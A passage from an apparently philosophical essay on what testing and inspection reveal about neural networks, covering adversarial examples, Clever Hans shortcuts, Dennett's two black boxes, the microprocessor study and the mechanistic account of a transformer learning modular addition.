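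A low error rate doesn't show that a detector's output carries information. Suppose 2 in every 100 pictures from the road contain a stop sign. A lamp with a cut wire never blinks, so it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but it carries no information, like the jammed program that gave everyone 550. A tester should therefore measure the two kinds of error separately, say with 10,000 pictures that contain stop signs and 10,000 that don't. If the lamp blinks for 95 per cent of the pictures with signs and 1 per cent of those without, then on the road a blink raises the probability of a stop sign from 2 per cent to about 66 per cent. Even if both true rates are worse than the measured ones by the full margin, a blink still raises it to about 45 per cent. The blink therefore carries information in the statistical sense, and the tester has established this without examining how the detector works.

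The bound applies only if the test pictures are independent random draws and the developers choose the network before they see the test results. Frames from one afternoon's video are not independent, even if there are 10,000 of them, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the developers try 1,000 versions on the same 10,000 pictures and keep the best, they need a margin of about 2.3 points to cover all the versions at once.

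The most important condition is that the test pictures come from the same population as the pictures the lamp will be used on. Stop signs in Japan are red triangles that point downwards, so a lamp might make almost no errors in a test on American roads and then miss nearly every stop sign in Tokyo. The theorem would still be true, because *e* is the error rate on American roads. This problem is called distribution shift, and testing on more American pictures doesn't protect against it. A lender faces the same problem when its borrowers change, because its old figures may no longer apply.

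So testing answers the objection only for new pictures of the kind that the developers sampled, where it gives a strong reason to expect S to go with stop signs. For other kinds of pictures, we need some idea of what S is or why it goes with stop signs, which the test result doesn't provide.

Cappelen and Dever conjecture that the evidence-only strategy and the content-based one may merge. Testing lends this some support, because a tester can't count errors until she has decided what should be present when the lamp blinks, and that decision looks rather like giving the blink a content. But she can make the decision for her own purposes. A paint manufacturer could test the same lamp as a detector of red paint, and get a different error rate, without claiming that a blink *means* red paint.

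### Patterns people cannot see

In the 2010s, researchers discovered *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a network go wrong, which showed that S could be something no human would think of. Buckner describes a picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence, after researchers made a change too small for people to see. Another team got a network to classify a real stop sign as a yield sign by putting stickers on it. These inputs aren't random draws from the road, so Hoeffding's bound doesn't cover them.

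Researchers first suspected that such mistakes came from quirks of a particular network. Some attacks depended on inspecting the network. For example, one team used full access to a face-recognition network's parameters to design a pattern for a pair of glasses, and the network then identified a man wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time. But adversarial pictures made for one network often fooled others that the attackers couldn't inspect, and even produced the same wrong labels. That would be unlikely if each network's mistakes came only from its own quirks.

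In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks share these weaknesses because they have all found the same real patterns in the data. They define a *feature* as any function *f* that assigns a number to a picture. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, so that it tends to point to the correct label. It is *robust* if the average stays positive even when an adversary can change every picture slightly. A useful feature that fails this second condition is *non-robust*. It predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can make it point to the wrong label.

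To find out whether such features exist, they built training sets in which almost nothing else could help. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered its pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person it was still obviously a dog, so the whole training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

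They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The table shows the accuracy on ordinary test pictures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
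| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7 per cent is the most striking figure, although it is the lowest in its column. A network that had learned from the visible shapes in that training set would call every dog a cat and do worse than guessing, which gets about 10 per cent. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 pictures, so the margin of error is again about 1.4 points, and chance can't explain the gap. The new network must have learned patterns that people don't notice but that correlate with the correct labels in ordinary pictures.

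Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't work like this. Preetum Nakkiran, they mention, constructed some that exploit no useful pattern, and a network trained on those doesn't learn to classify ordinary pictures. The phrase "patterns people cannot see" may also be slightly too strong, because Buckner reports experiments in which people guessed a network's labels for nonsense images well above chance, and others in which altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly.

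These results help Alfred up to a point. The lamp may be very good evidence of stop signs even if S includes patterns that nobody can see or name, and not understanding them is no reason to doubt it. But the results also limit what we can expect from inspection. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network does.

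Buckner thinks that a pattern that predicts well may still be an *artefact* of the method rather than a real feature of the objects. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of a bright light near the camera's view, but an astronomer would be wrong to catalogue it as an object in the sky. Buckner argues that machine learning needs a theory of such artefacts for neural networks. A held-out test can't supply one, because an artefact may predict just as well as a real feature.

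Researchers still debate what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a different cause in its title. *Superposition* means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. This would place at least part of the explanation in how the network represents its inputs, whereas the earlier paper placed it in the data. Both explanations could be partly right, and the 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues would still show that some of the patterns are predictive.

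### The tag on the horse pictures

Inspection has also exposed a cue that was easy to see once someone looked. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a standard collection of 9,963 photographs for training and testing image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a deep neural network and a system that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both had excellent accuracy on the VOC test photographs.

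They used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards through a single calculation and divides the output among the input pixels. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a *heat map*. When the neural network classified certain pictures as horses, its heat maps highlighted the horse and the rider. The heat maps for the Fisher-vector system highlighted the bottom left corner.

A small tag in that corner gave the picture's source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to Flickr, the photo-sharing site from which a program had gathered the pictures, and where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the Fisher-vector system became much less likely to answer "horse", while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto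 a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector system's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

They named this kind of behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. He was responding to unconscious movements by the people who questioned him. The test result was correct for pictures from that collection. In those pictures, a tag raised the probability of a horse, so it carried information about horses in the statistical sense. A larger sample of the same sort of picture would have confirmed the high accuracy. But it would be a mistake to expect the same accuracy on horses photographed by people who don't add tags.

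A misleading cue that runs through all the data can raise the training score and the test score together, so this isn't overfitting in the ordinary sense, where a model memorises its training cases and then does badly on held-out ones. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* makes this point about programs that were meant to pick out the mutations that drive cancer but instead learned to recognise the genes where such mutations are common. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists similar problems in many other fields, including medical-imaging models that rely on signs of which hospital or scanner an image came from.

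Inspection contributed something here that the held-out test could not, although it wasn't enough by itself. The heat map showed that the corner mattered, but as in the story of the tanks, the researchers had to look at the pictures to learn what was there and that it tended to appear with horses. The cutting and pasting was an experiment on the system's inputs and outputs, which anyone could have done without a heat map if they had thought of it. The heat map led the researchers to their suspicion, which let them predict which kind of shift would make the system fail. They could not have predicted that from an accuracy figure alone.

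Inspection can also miss flaws. The neural network, which had seemed sensible on the horse pictures, partly used borders added to the pictures to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so a preparation step added borders to the others, and in aeroplane pictures these were mostly plain blue. The researchers had gone through heat maps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing the problem. They found it only after a program had sorted the heat maps into groups by similarity.

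### Judging accuracy from the weights alone

In the cases so far, finding out how reliable a system was always involved looking at pictures, but some researchers have tried to do it from the weights alone. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four collections of pictures. Each classifier had 4,970 weights, which they summarised with 56 statistics, such as the average and the largest weight in each layer. For each collection, they fitted a prediction program on 15,000 classifiers whose accuracy they had already measured, then used it to predict the accuracy of the rest.

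Its *R*² was above 0.98 on all four collections, which means that its average squared error was less than 2 per cent of what one would get by guessing the average accuracy every time. Part of the task was probably easy, since many of the networks had barely learned anything and performed at about chance. Still, the predictions were far better than most people would have expected from such crude statistics.

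There is good reason to suspect that the method worked only because the researchers had fitted it on networks of known accuracy. The 15,000 known accuracies came from held-out tests with labelled pictures, and those tests supplied the information about the world. Unterthiner and colleagues note that their predictor depends implicitly on the data. Accuracy is an average over some population of pictures and labels, and they can treat it as a function of the weights only because they hold that population fixed. If the population changes, the accuracy can change even if the weights don't.

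But the suspicion doesn't explain everything. The researchers also applied a predictor fitted on one collection to networks trained on another. Its accuracy estimates were off, as one would expect when most networks in one collection score above 60 per cent and the best in another scores 55. But it still ranked the networks fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.80, which means it put roughly 80 to 90 per cent of pairs in the right order. On much larger networks, the correlations with test accuracy fell to between 0.28 and 0.59. Successful networks seem to share some property of their weights across tasks, although the researchers couldn't reduce it to a simple rule.

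In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) treated each layer's weights as a matrix **W** and computed the eigenvalues of **W**ᵀ**W**, numbers that describe how strongly the weights in the layer are correlated. In a trained network, the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as λ^−α. A theory with roots in statistical physics predicts that better networks have a smaller α. The researchers calculated α and several related measures for hundreds of published networks without fitting the measures to accuracies, and only then compared them with the accuracies other people had reported.

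This worked well within a family of similar networks. All four of their main measures put the five networks in the ResNet family in the right order, and the best one had an *R*² of 0.89 on a larger group of 19. (Unlike the ordering, the *R*² figures rely on known accuracies, because they come from a straight line fitted to them.) Martin and colleagues advise caution in comparing networks of very different designs. Their measures also went wrong on two early OpenAI language models, GPT and GPT2-small, which had the same design but different training data. A lower value of their weighted measure is supposed to indicate a better model, but the poorly trained GPT got 7.01 and the much better GPT2-small got 9.62. They attributed this to unusually small values in some of GPT's layers, and found that α on its own was better at separating well-trained from poorly trained models.

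So the success of such methods doesn't come only from fitting them on known cases. But they can miss whether a network's outputs are matched to the right names. If a network sorts pictures into ten classes and is right 95 per cent of the time, we can rearrange its last layer so that every output moves one place along the list. It then answers "deer" where it used to answer "cat", and so on, and is right at most 5 per cent of the time. The layer contains the same numbers in a different order, so all 56 of Unterthiner and colleagues' statistics stay the same, and so do all of Martin and colleagues' eigenvalues. These measures seem to reflect how thoroughly training has shaped the weights, and they correlate with accuracy because people who publish networks have nearly always matched the outputs to the right names.

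## Two sealed boxes joined by a wire, and a fully mapped microprocessor

A classifier with rearranged outputs runs without faults, but its answers no longer match the pictures. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a fable about nearly the opposite case, in which two machines almost always agree but the scientists who take them apart can't explain why.

Box A has two buttons, α and β. A long copper wire joins it to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber lamp. The red lamp flashes whenever someone presses α, and the green lamp whenever someone presses β. Scientists try this a few billion times and find no exceptions. Cutting the wire stops the effect, so they tap the wire. They find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits (ones and zeros), rather than the simple signal they expected, such as a low voltage for α and a high one for β.

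The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can follow any string through a few billion operations to the flash of a lamp, and they understand every step. But when they alter strings from box A or try random ones, the amber lamp nearly always flashes. Box A contains an ordinary computer of a different make, running a different program. It reads a clock at each button press, which explains why the strings never repeat. The scientists still can't tell which lamp a new string will light without running it through box B or simulating box B by hand.

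Then Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, turn up. Al had spent years filling box A's database with truths about everything from baseball to biology, and had added a program that deduces further truths from them. Bo, who is Swedish, had done much the same for box B in a different programming language. When someone presses α, box A picks a statement that is true according to its database, writes it in English using ASCII (a standard code that gives each character a pattern of bits), and fills the rest of the string with random bits. When someone presses β, it sends a falsehood instead. Box B translates the sentence into its own format and checks it against Bo's database. It flashes red for a truth, green for a falsehood, and amber for anything that isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can light the red lamp at will by sending the code for a true sentence, such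 as "Whales don't fly".

### The argument in steps

Dennett concludes that nobody can explain the regularity without treating the strings as statements about a world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The scientists can explain any single flash by tracing the bits and operations that led to it.
2. They can't find anything that all the α traces have in common, apart from the button at one end and the red lamp at the other.
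3. So the traces don't explain why α *always* gives red.
4. Someone who knows that the strings are English sentences, and that both databases describe the same world, can explain this and can also compose new red strings.
5. No usable description of the strings does the same job without mentioning truth or something close to it.
6. Therefore, someone can know every step of a mechanism and still be unable to explain a regularity in what it does.

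Step 5 has to include "something close to it" because the red strings aren't exactly the true ones. Al and Bo entered some facts that later turned out to be false, and some truths are too long for 10,000 bits. A better definition of a red string would be a fairly short English sentence that is true according to box B's database.

Step 5 is also the easiest to doubt. Dennett (2010) reprints the fable with a postscript in *Two Black Boxes*. He grants that some property of the bits alone must separate the red strings from the green ones, since both boxes are only computers. But he thinks this property would be far too complicated for anyone to use, whereas "true" is a short description that lets people produce new examples. He thinks we would have a similar problem if we tried to list the physical properties shared by every sound that English speakers hear as "r".

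In the fable, Dennett guarantees step 5 partly by stipulation. He gives box B a different programming language so that nobody could feasibly discover a simple match between the databases. He assumes the scientists fail to decipher the programs, and says he could add encryption to ensure this. He also admits human scientists would surely have tried ASCII, so he suggests sending the boxes to Mars.

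Even Martian investigators should be able to learn more about the boxes than they do in the fable. At eight bits per character, the sentence "Houses are bigger than peanuts." takes up 248 bits, and the other 9,752 are random filler. A Martian who flipped one bit at random would hit the filler more than 97 times in 100, and the red lamp would flash as before. Yet in the fable, the amber lamp nearly always comes on after such changes. With real boxes, flipping bits one at a time would show where the message ends. Collecting many messages would show that every eighth bit is always 0, as it is in ASCII, so the Martians could infer that the bits come in groups of eight.

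If they then deciphered both programs, they might find that each database is a web of linked items, and that the two webs have nearly the same shape. They would then understand how α leads to red, because box A sends whatever its own web supports, and box B's web supports the same things. They could know all this without knowing that a certain item stands for whales.

The Martians would still want to know why the webs match. Al and Bo might have described the same world independently, or Bo might have copied Al's work. A teacher who suspects two students of copying looks for mistakes they share, but she needs to know the right answers to recognise a mistake. The Martians can't identify mistakes from the databases alone. They would have to find out something about whales, or about Al and Bo.

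### A wider view or a higher level

A reductionist, who thinks physics can in principle explain everything that other sciences explain, has a good reply to Dennett. The scientists looked only at two boxes and a wire. A physical account that also covered Al and Bo, their keyboards, their reference books and the whales would show how every entry got into each database, and so it would leave nothing out. On this view, the scientists failed because their investigation was too narrow in *scope*, and they could have widened it while staying at the same physical *level*.

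Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, notes that reductionism shouldn't require a person's beliefs to depend entirely on what is inside her skin. If her beliefs depend partly on her surroundings and her past, the physical facts that determine them include facts about both.

Another of Dennett's examples helps the reductionist. Two friends are about to be taken prisoner by captors who know English but little about the friends' world. They agree to send Morse code by saying something true for each dash and something false for each dot. "Birds lay eggs, and toads fly" is then dash-dot, the letter N. The captors understand every word, and may even know Morse code, but they can't read the message unless they know whether toads fly. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Dennett that Al and Bo were using the world as a "one-time pad", a secret key that a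 sender and a receiver share. The captors need to know more about the world. Moving to a higher level wouldn't help them, because they already treat the sentences as sentences.

Dennett nevertheless thinks the level of explanation matters, however wide its scope. He imagines someone who knows every causal detail in the life of every giraffe that ever lived. He claims this person still couldn't explain why giraffes have long necks without asking what reasons there were for having them.

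This seems half right. Suppose giraffes with longer necks left more young. Someone with the complete record could calculate this, and would then have much of the explanation for their long necks. But first she would have to think of grouping giraffes by neck length and counting their young, and she wouldn't get that idea from a list of particle positions. Similarly, a complete physical record of Earth would include Al typing "Whales don't fly" and a great many whales not flying. To see how these events are related, a reader would have to realise that the sentence is about whales. So the wide physical account includes all the facts, but it may not explain anything to a reader who doesn't know how to sort them.

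On questions like Lucie's, a reductionist who makes the reply about scope already concedes a good deal, because a scientist who follows Al back to his reference books is no longer just inspecting how box A is implemented. The reductionist and Dennett can therefore agree that looking inside the boxes is not enough to explain why they match, even if they disagree about which vocabulary the full explanation needs.

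The explanation of why α gives red doesn't depend on the boxes borrowing their meaning from Al and Bo, although some philosophers would say the fable works only because they do. Dennett replies that he could have filled the boxes with two robots that had spent years gathering their own facts. The robots' databases would match because the robots had explored the same world, whether or not we say that the databases' contents had meaning of their own.

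### The square peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example in which level matters but scope doesn't. A board has a square hole, 1 inch on each side, and a round hole, 1 inch across. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one, because each of its faces is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes, and the rigidity of the peg and board, explain this. A list of their molecules would only bury the explanation in irrelevant detail, because a peg made of something quite different would behave the same way.

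Sober isn't convinced. It would be a mistake to say that the peg doesn't fit because it is green, since its colour has no effect on the fit, but its molecules do have an effect. An account of them may be tedious and "explain too much", but it still explains why the peg doesn't fit. He compares this to research on smoking, where discovering which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer explains more about why smokers get it, even if the harmful ingredients vary between cigarettes. Putnam also argued that more general explanations are better because science looks for laws. Sober answers that there may be laws about the details too.

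Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, defends Putnam's conclusion without relying on the variety of possible materials. The geometrical explanation uses only the side of the square, the diameter of the circle, and the stiffness of the peg and board. The molecular explanation involves further quantities, such as the angles between bonds. Even if pegs could be made of only one material, the geometrical explanation would still be better in one respect, because it would leave out quantities that don't matter to the question.

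Which details matter depends on the question, though. Haug also mentions Alan Garfinkel's example of a rabbit that gets eaten in an area full of foxes. Garfinkel preferred to explain this by the number of foxes rather than by the reaction times of individual animals. The number of foxes is a good explanation of why a rabbit there was likely to die, but to explain why this rabbit died on Tuesday while the one beside it escaped, we might need the reaction times.

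Around 1990, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way to keep both kinds of explanation. Suppose boiling water cracks a sealed glass flask. Particular molecules broke the glass by striking it hard enough, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecules would do so, whichever ones they were. Jackson and Pettit called an explanation that cites the temperature a *program explanation*. The temperature is not the direct cause of the crack but ensures that there will be one, much as a computer program ensures that some electrical event in the machine will produce the result.

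Jackson and Pettit's account also helps with a dispute inside the fable, where some philosophers object that truth is too abstract to cause a lamp to flash. On their account, truth doesn't have to move any electrons itself. Pressing α ensures that the string contains a sentence that box A's database counts as true. Because the databases largely agree, some sequence of operations in box B will then almost certainly make the red lamp flash. The agreement explains why this was almost certain to happen, whichever sequence a trace shows for this particular press.

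The boxes differ from the peg in that the reason their two databases agree isn't in either box. Anyone with a ruler can find the peg's size and shape, so examining the peg and board is enough to find the explanation, provided that one measures the right things.

The lower-level explanation is sometimes the better one. Ned Block (1997), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, points out that an explanation that cites a bug in a program applies to every computer running the program, whatever its hardware. But a hardware explanation can cover errors caused by vibration, which someone thinking only about the program would miss. In Dennett's fable, about one press in a billion lights the wrong lamp. Al and Bo may have entered different dates for some battle, or a bit may have flipped in one computer's memory. A scientist would have to trace that particular press to find out.

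### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Dennett stipulated that his scientists would fail. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something similar on a real processor that engineers already understood. This was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari Video Game System. They applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to see whether these would lead to what engineers know about the chip.

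"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used more complete data about a chip than any neuroscientist has had about a human brain. An earlier team had dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. Another 1,018 simpler transistors didn't show up in the photographs, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit. The resulting simulation could run old video games, and it gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment.

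Jonas and Kording chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". In one experiment, which imitated the study of brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to draw a first picture | Number of transistors | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
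| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game when damaged belong to small circuits with simple jobs, such as adding binary digits. One game needed them before its first picture and the others didn't. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The 1,565 transistors that made no difference when damaged may still matter, because this test would have missed a fault that ruined the scoring ten minutes into a game.

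Jonas and Kording's other analyses also produced tidy results that did little to explain how the chip works. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some brain cells respond to particular sights. But the five examples they show have no direct role in setting the brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the chip's computation. Their analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.

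Some of the results were partly right. One method, called Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly suggested that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. So the analysis did pick up these signals, but someone who didn't already know about them would have had little reason to single them out.

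The paper *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* sums up the result by saying that intervening on the processor could not explain how it worked. Jonas and Kording's own conclusion is weaker. They write that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking". On his website, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas likewise describes the goal as highlighting deficiencies in contemporary techniques.

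Jonas and Kording's own conclusion seems right, since engineers do understand the chip. They suggest that they would have done better if they could have made the chip repeat one sum while they damaged it, or if they had known to look for adding circuits. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes another approach, in which researchers work out what each module of the chip does and then use the wiring diagram to fit the modules together. But nobody is sure what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a similar hierarchy.

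But better methods wouldn't fix one part of the failure. The same chip in an Atari console ran whichever game cartridge the player inserted, so the difference between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders was in the instructions on the cartridges. An inspector with perfect methods could find every adding circuit in the chip and still not know why a gorilla appears on the screen. She would have to read the cartridge as well. She would also need to know something about gorillas and the people who draw them to explain why certain dots on the screen count as a gorilla.

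The study gives good reason to be suspicious when someone switches off one part of a network, sees one task fail, and names the part after that task. It still leaves open the possibility that inspection can reveal how a system computes.

### An AND gate that is also an OR gate

Engineers describe the chip's smallest circuits as logic gates. An AND gate gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. But wires carry voltages, so somebody has to decide which voltage counts as 1. A circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high voltage counts as 1, and an OR gate if low voltage does.

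| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the table for AND, and the fourth is the table for OR. The circuit is the same in both, and no measurement of its voltages would favour either reading.

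A *full adder* adds three binary digits, two from the numbers being added and one carried from the previous column, and it still adds when the labels are swapped. If the inputs are high, low and low, the sum wire is high and the carry wire is low. With high as 1, this represents 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. With low as 1, the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, the sum digit is 0 and the carry is 1, which correctly gives binary 10, or 2. Both labellings also give correct results for every other combination of inputs, but there are stranger ways of labelling the wires under which the circuit doesn't add.

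Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes the ambiguous circuit one gate or the other. Oron Shagrir has argued that when a device fits several computational descriptions at once, what its states represent helps determine which one applies. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks we can determine this without appealing to representation, by looking at how the component functions in the larger system and its surroundings. Joe Dewhurst denies that there is anything to determine, because in his view the computation is just the pattern of voltages, and "AND" and "OR" are two descriptions of it.

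To compare these views, suppose the circuit is installed in a factory machine with two safety doors. Each sensor sends a high voltage when its door is closed, and the motor runs only when the circuit's output is high. With high as 1, the circuit lets the motor run if the left door AND the right door are closed. With low as 1, it stops the motor if the left door OR the right door is open. Both statements correctly describe the same safety rule. We had to look at the factory to learn that the voltages had anything to do with doors, because examining the circuit alone could not have shown us that. But even after looking, we don't have to choose between AND and OR. Dewhurst seems right about this installation, although use and environment still determine what the circuit's output signals to the motor.

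Dennett makes a similar argument about a coin detector built for American quarters and shipped to Panama, where quarter-balboas also set it off. An engineer who examined it on arrival could list the jobs it would be good for, including detecting quarter-balboas. But its "accept" state could mean different things in different places, and Dennett thinks it means none of them until the machine has an established role. He adds that there is no exact moment when this happens. If he is right, inspection can narrow down what a state *could* mean. For example, it could show that a device that accepts both feathers and coins would not work as a coin detector anywhere.

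### Describing a system as "just" its parts

People can expect too much from low-level descriptions, as the examples so far show. They also make the opposite mistake of using such a description to deny that a system does anything interesting. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this the *Redescription Fallacy*. An example is arguing that a language model can't have a certain ability because it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. The description may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further reason to think such a system couldn't have the ability. The program that tests for prime numbers, for example, does so entirely by switching voltages.

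Some of the philosophers in Dennett's fable come close to this fallacy when they insist that red and green are just complicated properties of bits, and stop there. The strings can have those properties and also be true and false sentences. Someone can avoid the fallacy without believing that the boxes think. Dennett calls them automated encyclopedias and says they are agents only in the minimal sense that a thermostat is.

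How a system works internally can still count against it. Millière and Buckner discuss a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, now known as "Blockhead". It holds a conversation as well as any adult, but only by looking up replies that a large team stored in advance. Because of how it produces its answers, most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent. A language model could be doing something similar in places, since networks of this kind can memorise random labels for millions of examples. Millière and Buckner propose treating this as the default hypothesis, but argue that the evidence is against it, because language models can also combine patterns from their training data into new outputs.

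"It just looks up stored answers" is a much more informative objection than "it just multiplies matrices", because a network that memorised its answers and one that worked them out would both multiply matrices. To find out which kind of network they have, researchers can test it on held-out data or try to reverse-engineer it.

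## A network that learned to add

Researchers have reverse-engineered a few small networks in unusual detail. In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and we subtract 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7.

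The network is a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Its input is three symbols, or *tokens*: two numbers followed by an equals sign. It scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

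At first the network memorised the training sums. It soon got all of them right, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. The network must by then have been working the answers out somehow, because a stored table of the training answers couldn't have produced this result.

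### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. We can follow the steps with a smaller sum, 3 + 4 modulo 5, which equals 2.

First, each number *x* becomes a point on the circle at angle *wx*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, *P* is the modulus, and *k*, the *frequency*, is a whole number. With *P* = 5 and *k* = 1, *w* is 72 degrees. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951.

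Next, the network combines the two points according to a pair of school trigonometry formulas:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 3 and 4 these give −0.809 and 0.588, which is the point at 144 degrees, where the number 2 sits.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* by comparing its point with this one:

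cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The candidate 2 scores 1. The candidates 1 and 3 score 0.309, and 0 and 4 score −0.809.

One frequency is enough for a modulus of 5, but with 113 numbers on the circle, the runner-up would score 0.998, and a small error could put it ahead. The trained network mainly uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

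### Tests of the account

Nobody had programmed this method into the network. Nanda and colleagues inferred it from regular waves in the weights and activations, then tested it in several ways.

The network produces about 1.4 million scores across all possible sums. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the log loss on the test sums to about a fifth of its original value. So most of what the formula left out seems to have been noise that made the network slightly worse.

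They also removed parts of the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Another test involved the layer of 512 neurons just before the output. According to them, the output depends on only ten patterns of activity across those neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten patterns halved the loss. Removing them instead raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

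These tests are much more convincing than switching off single transistors in a games console, because the account predicted which removals would hurt the network's performance and which would improve it.

Nanda and colleagues also used this account to find progress that a held-out test had missed. They measured how well saved copies of the half-trained network did with only the five frequencies. Performance began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on the test sums jumped. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely, but adds that they typically derive the measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues did the same, so they did not forecast the jump.

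### Why the answers are right

The formula provably gives the right answer the highest score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) is *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113 turns, so a perfect score requires 113 to divide *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Since 113 is prime and doesn't divide any of the five frequencies *k*, it must divide *a* + *b* − *c*. The only *c* between 0 and 112 that satisfies this is the sum of *a* and *b* modulo 113.

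Inspection explains so much here because the subject matter is mathematical, as it was with the prime checker. Zednik's *f′* is a mathematical function in this case, rather than a regularity among actual borrowers as it is for a loan program, so nobody has to collect data about it.

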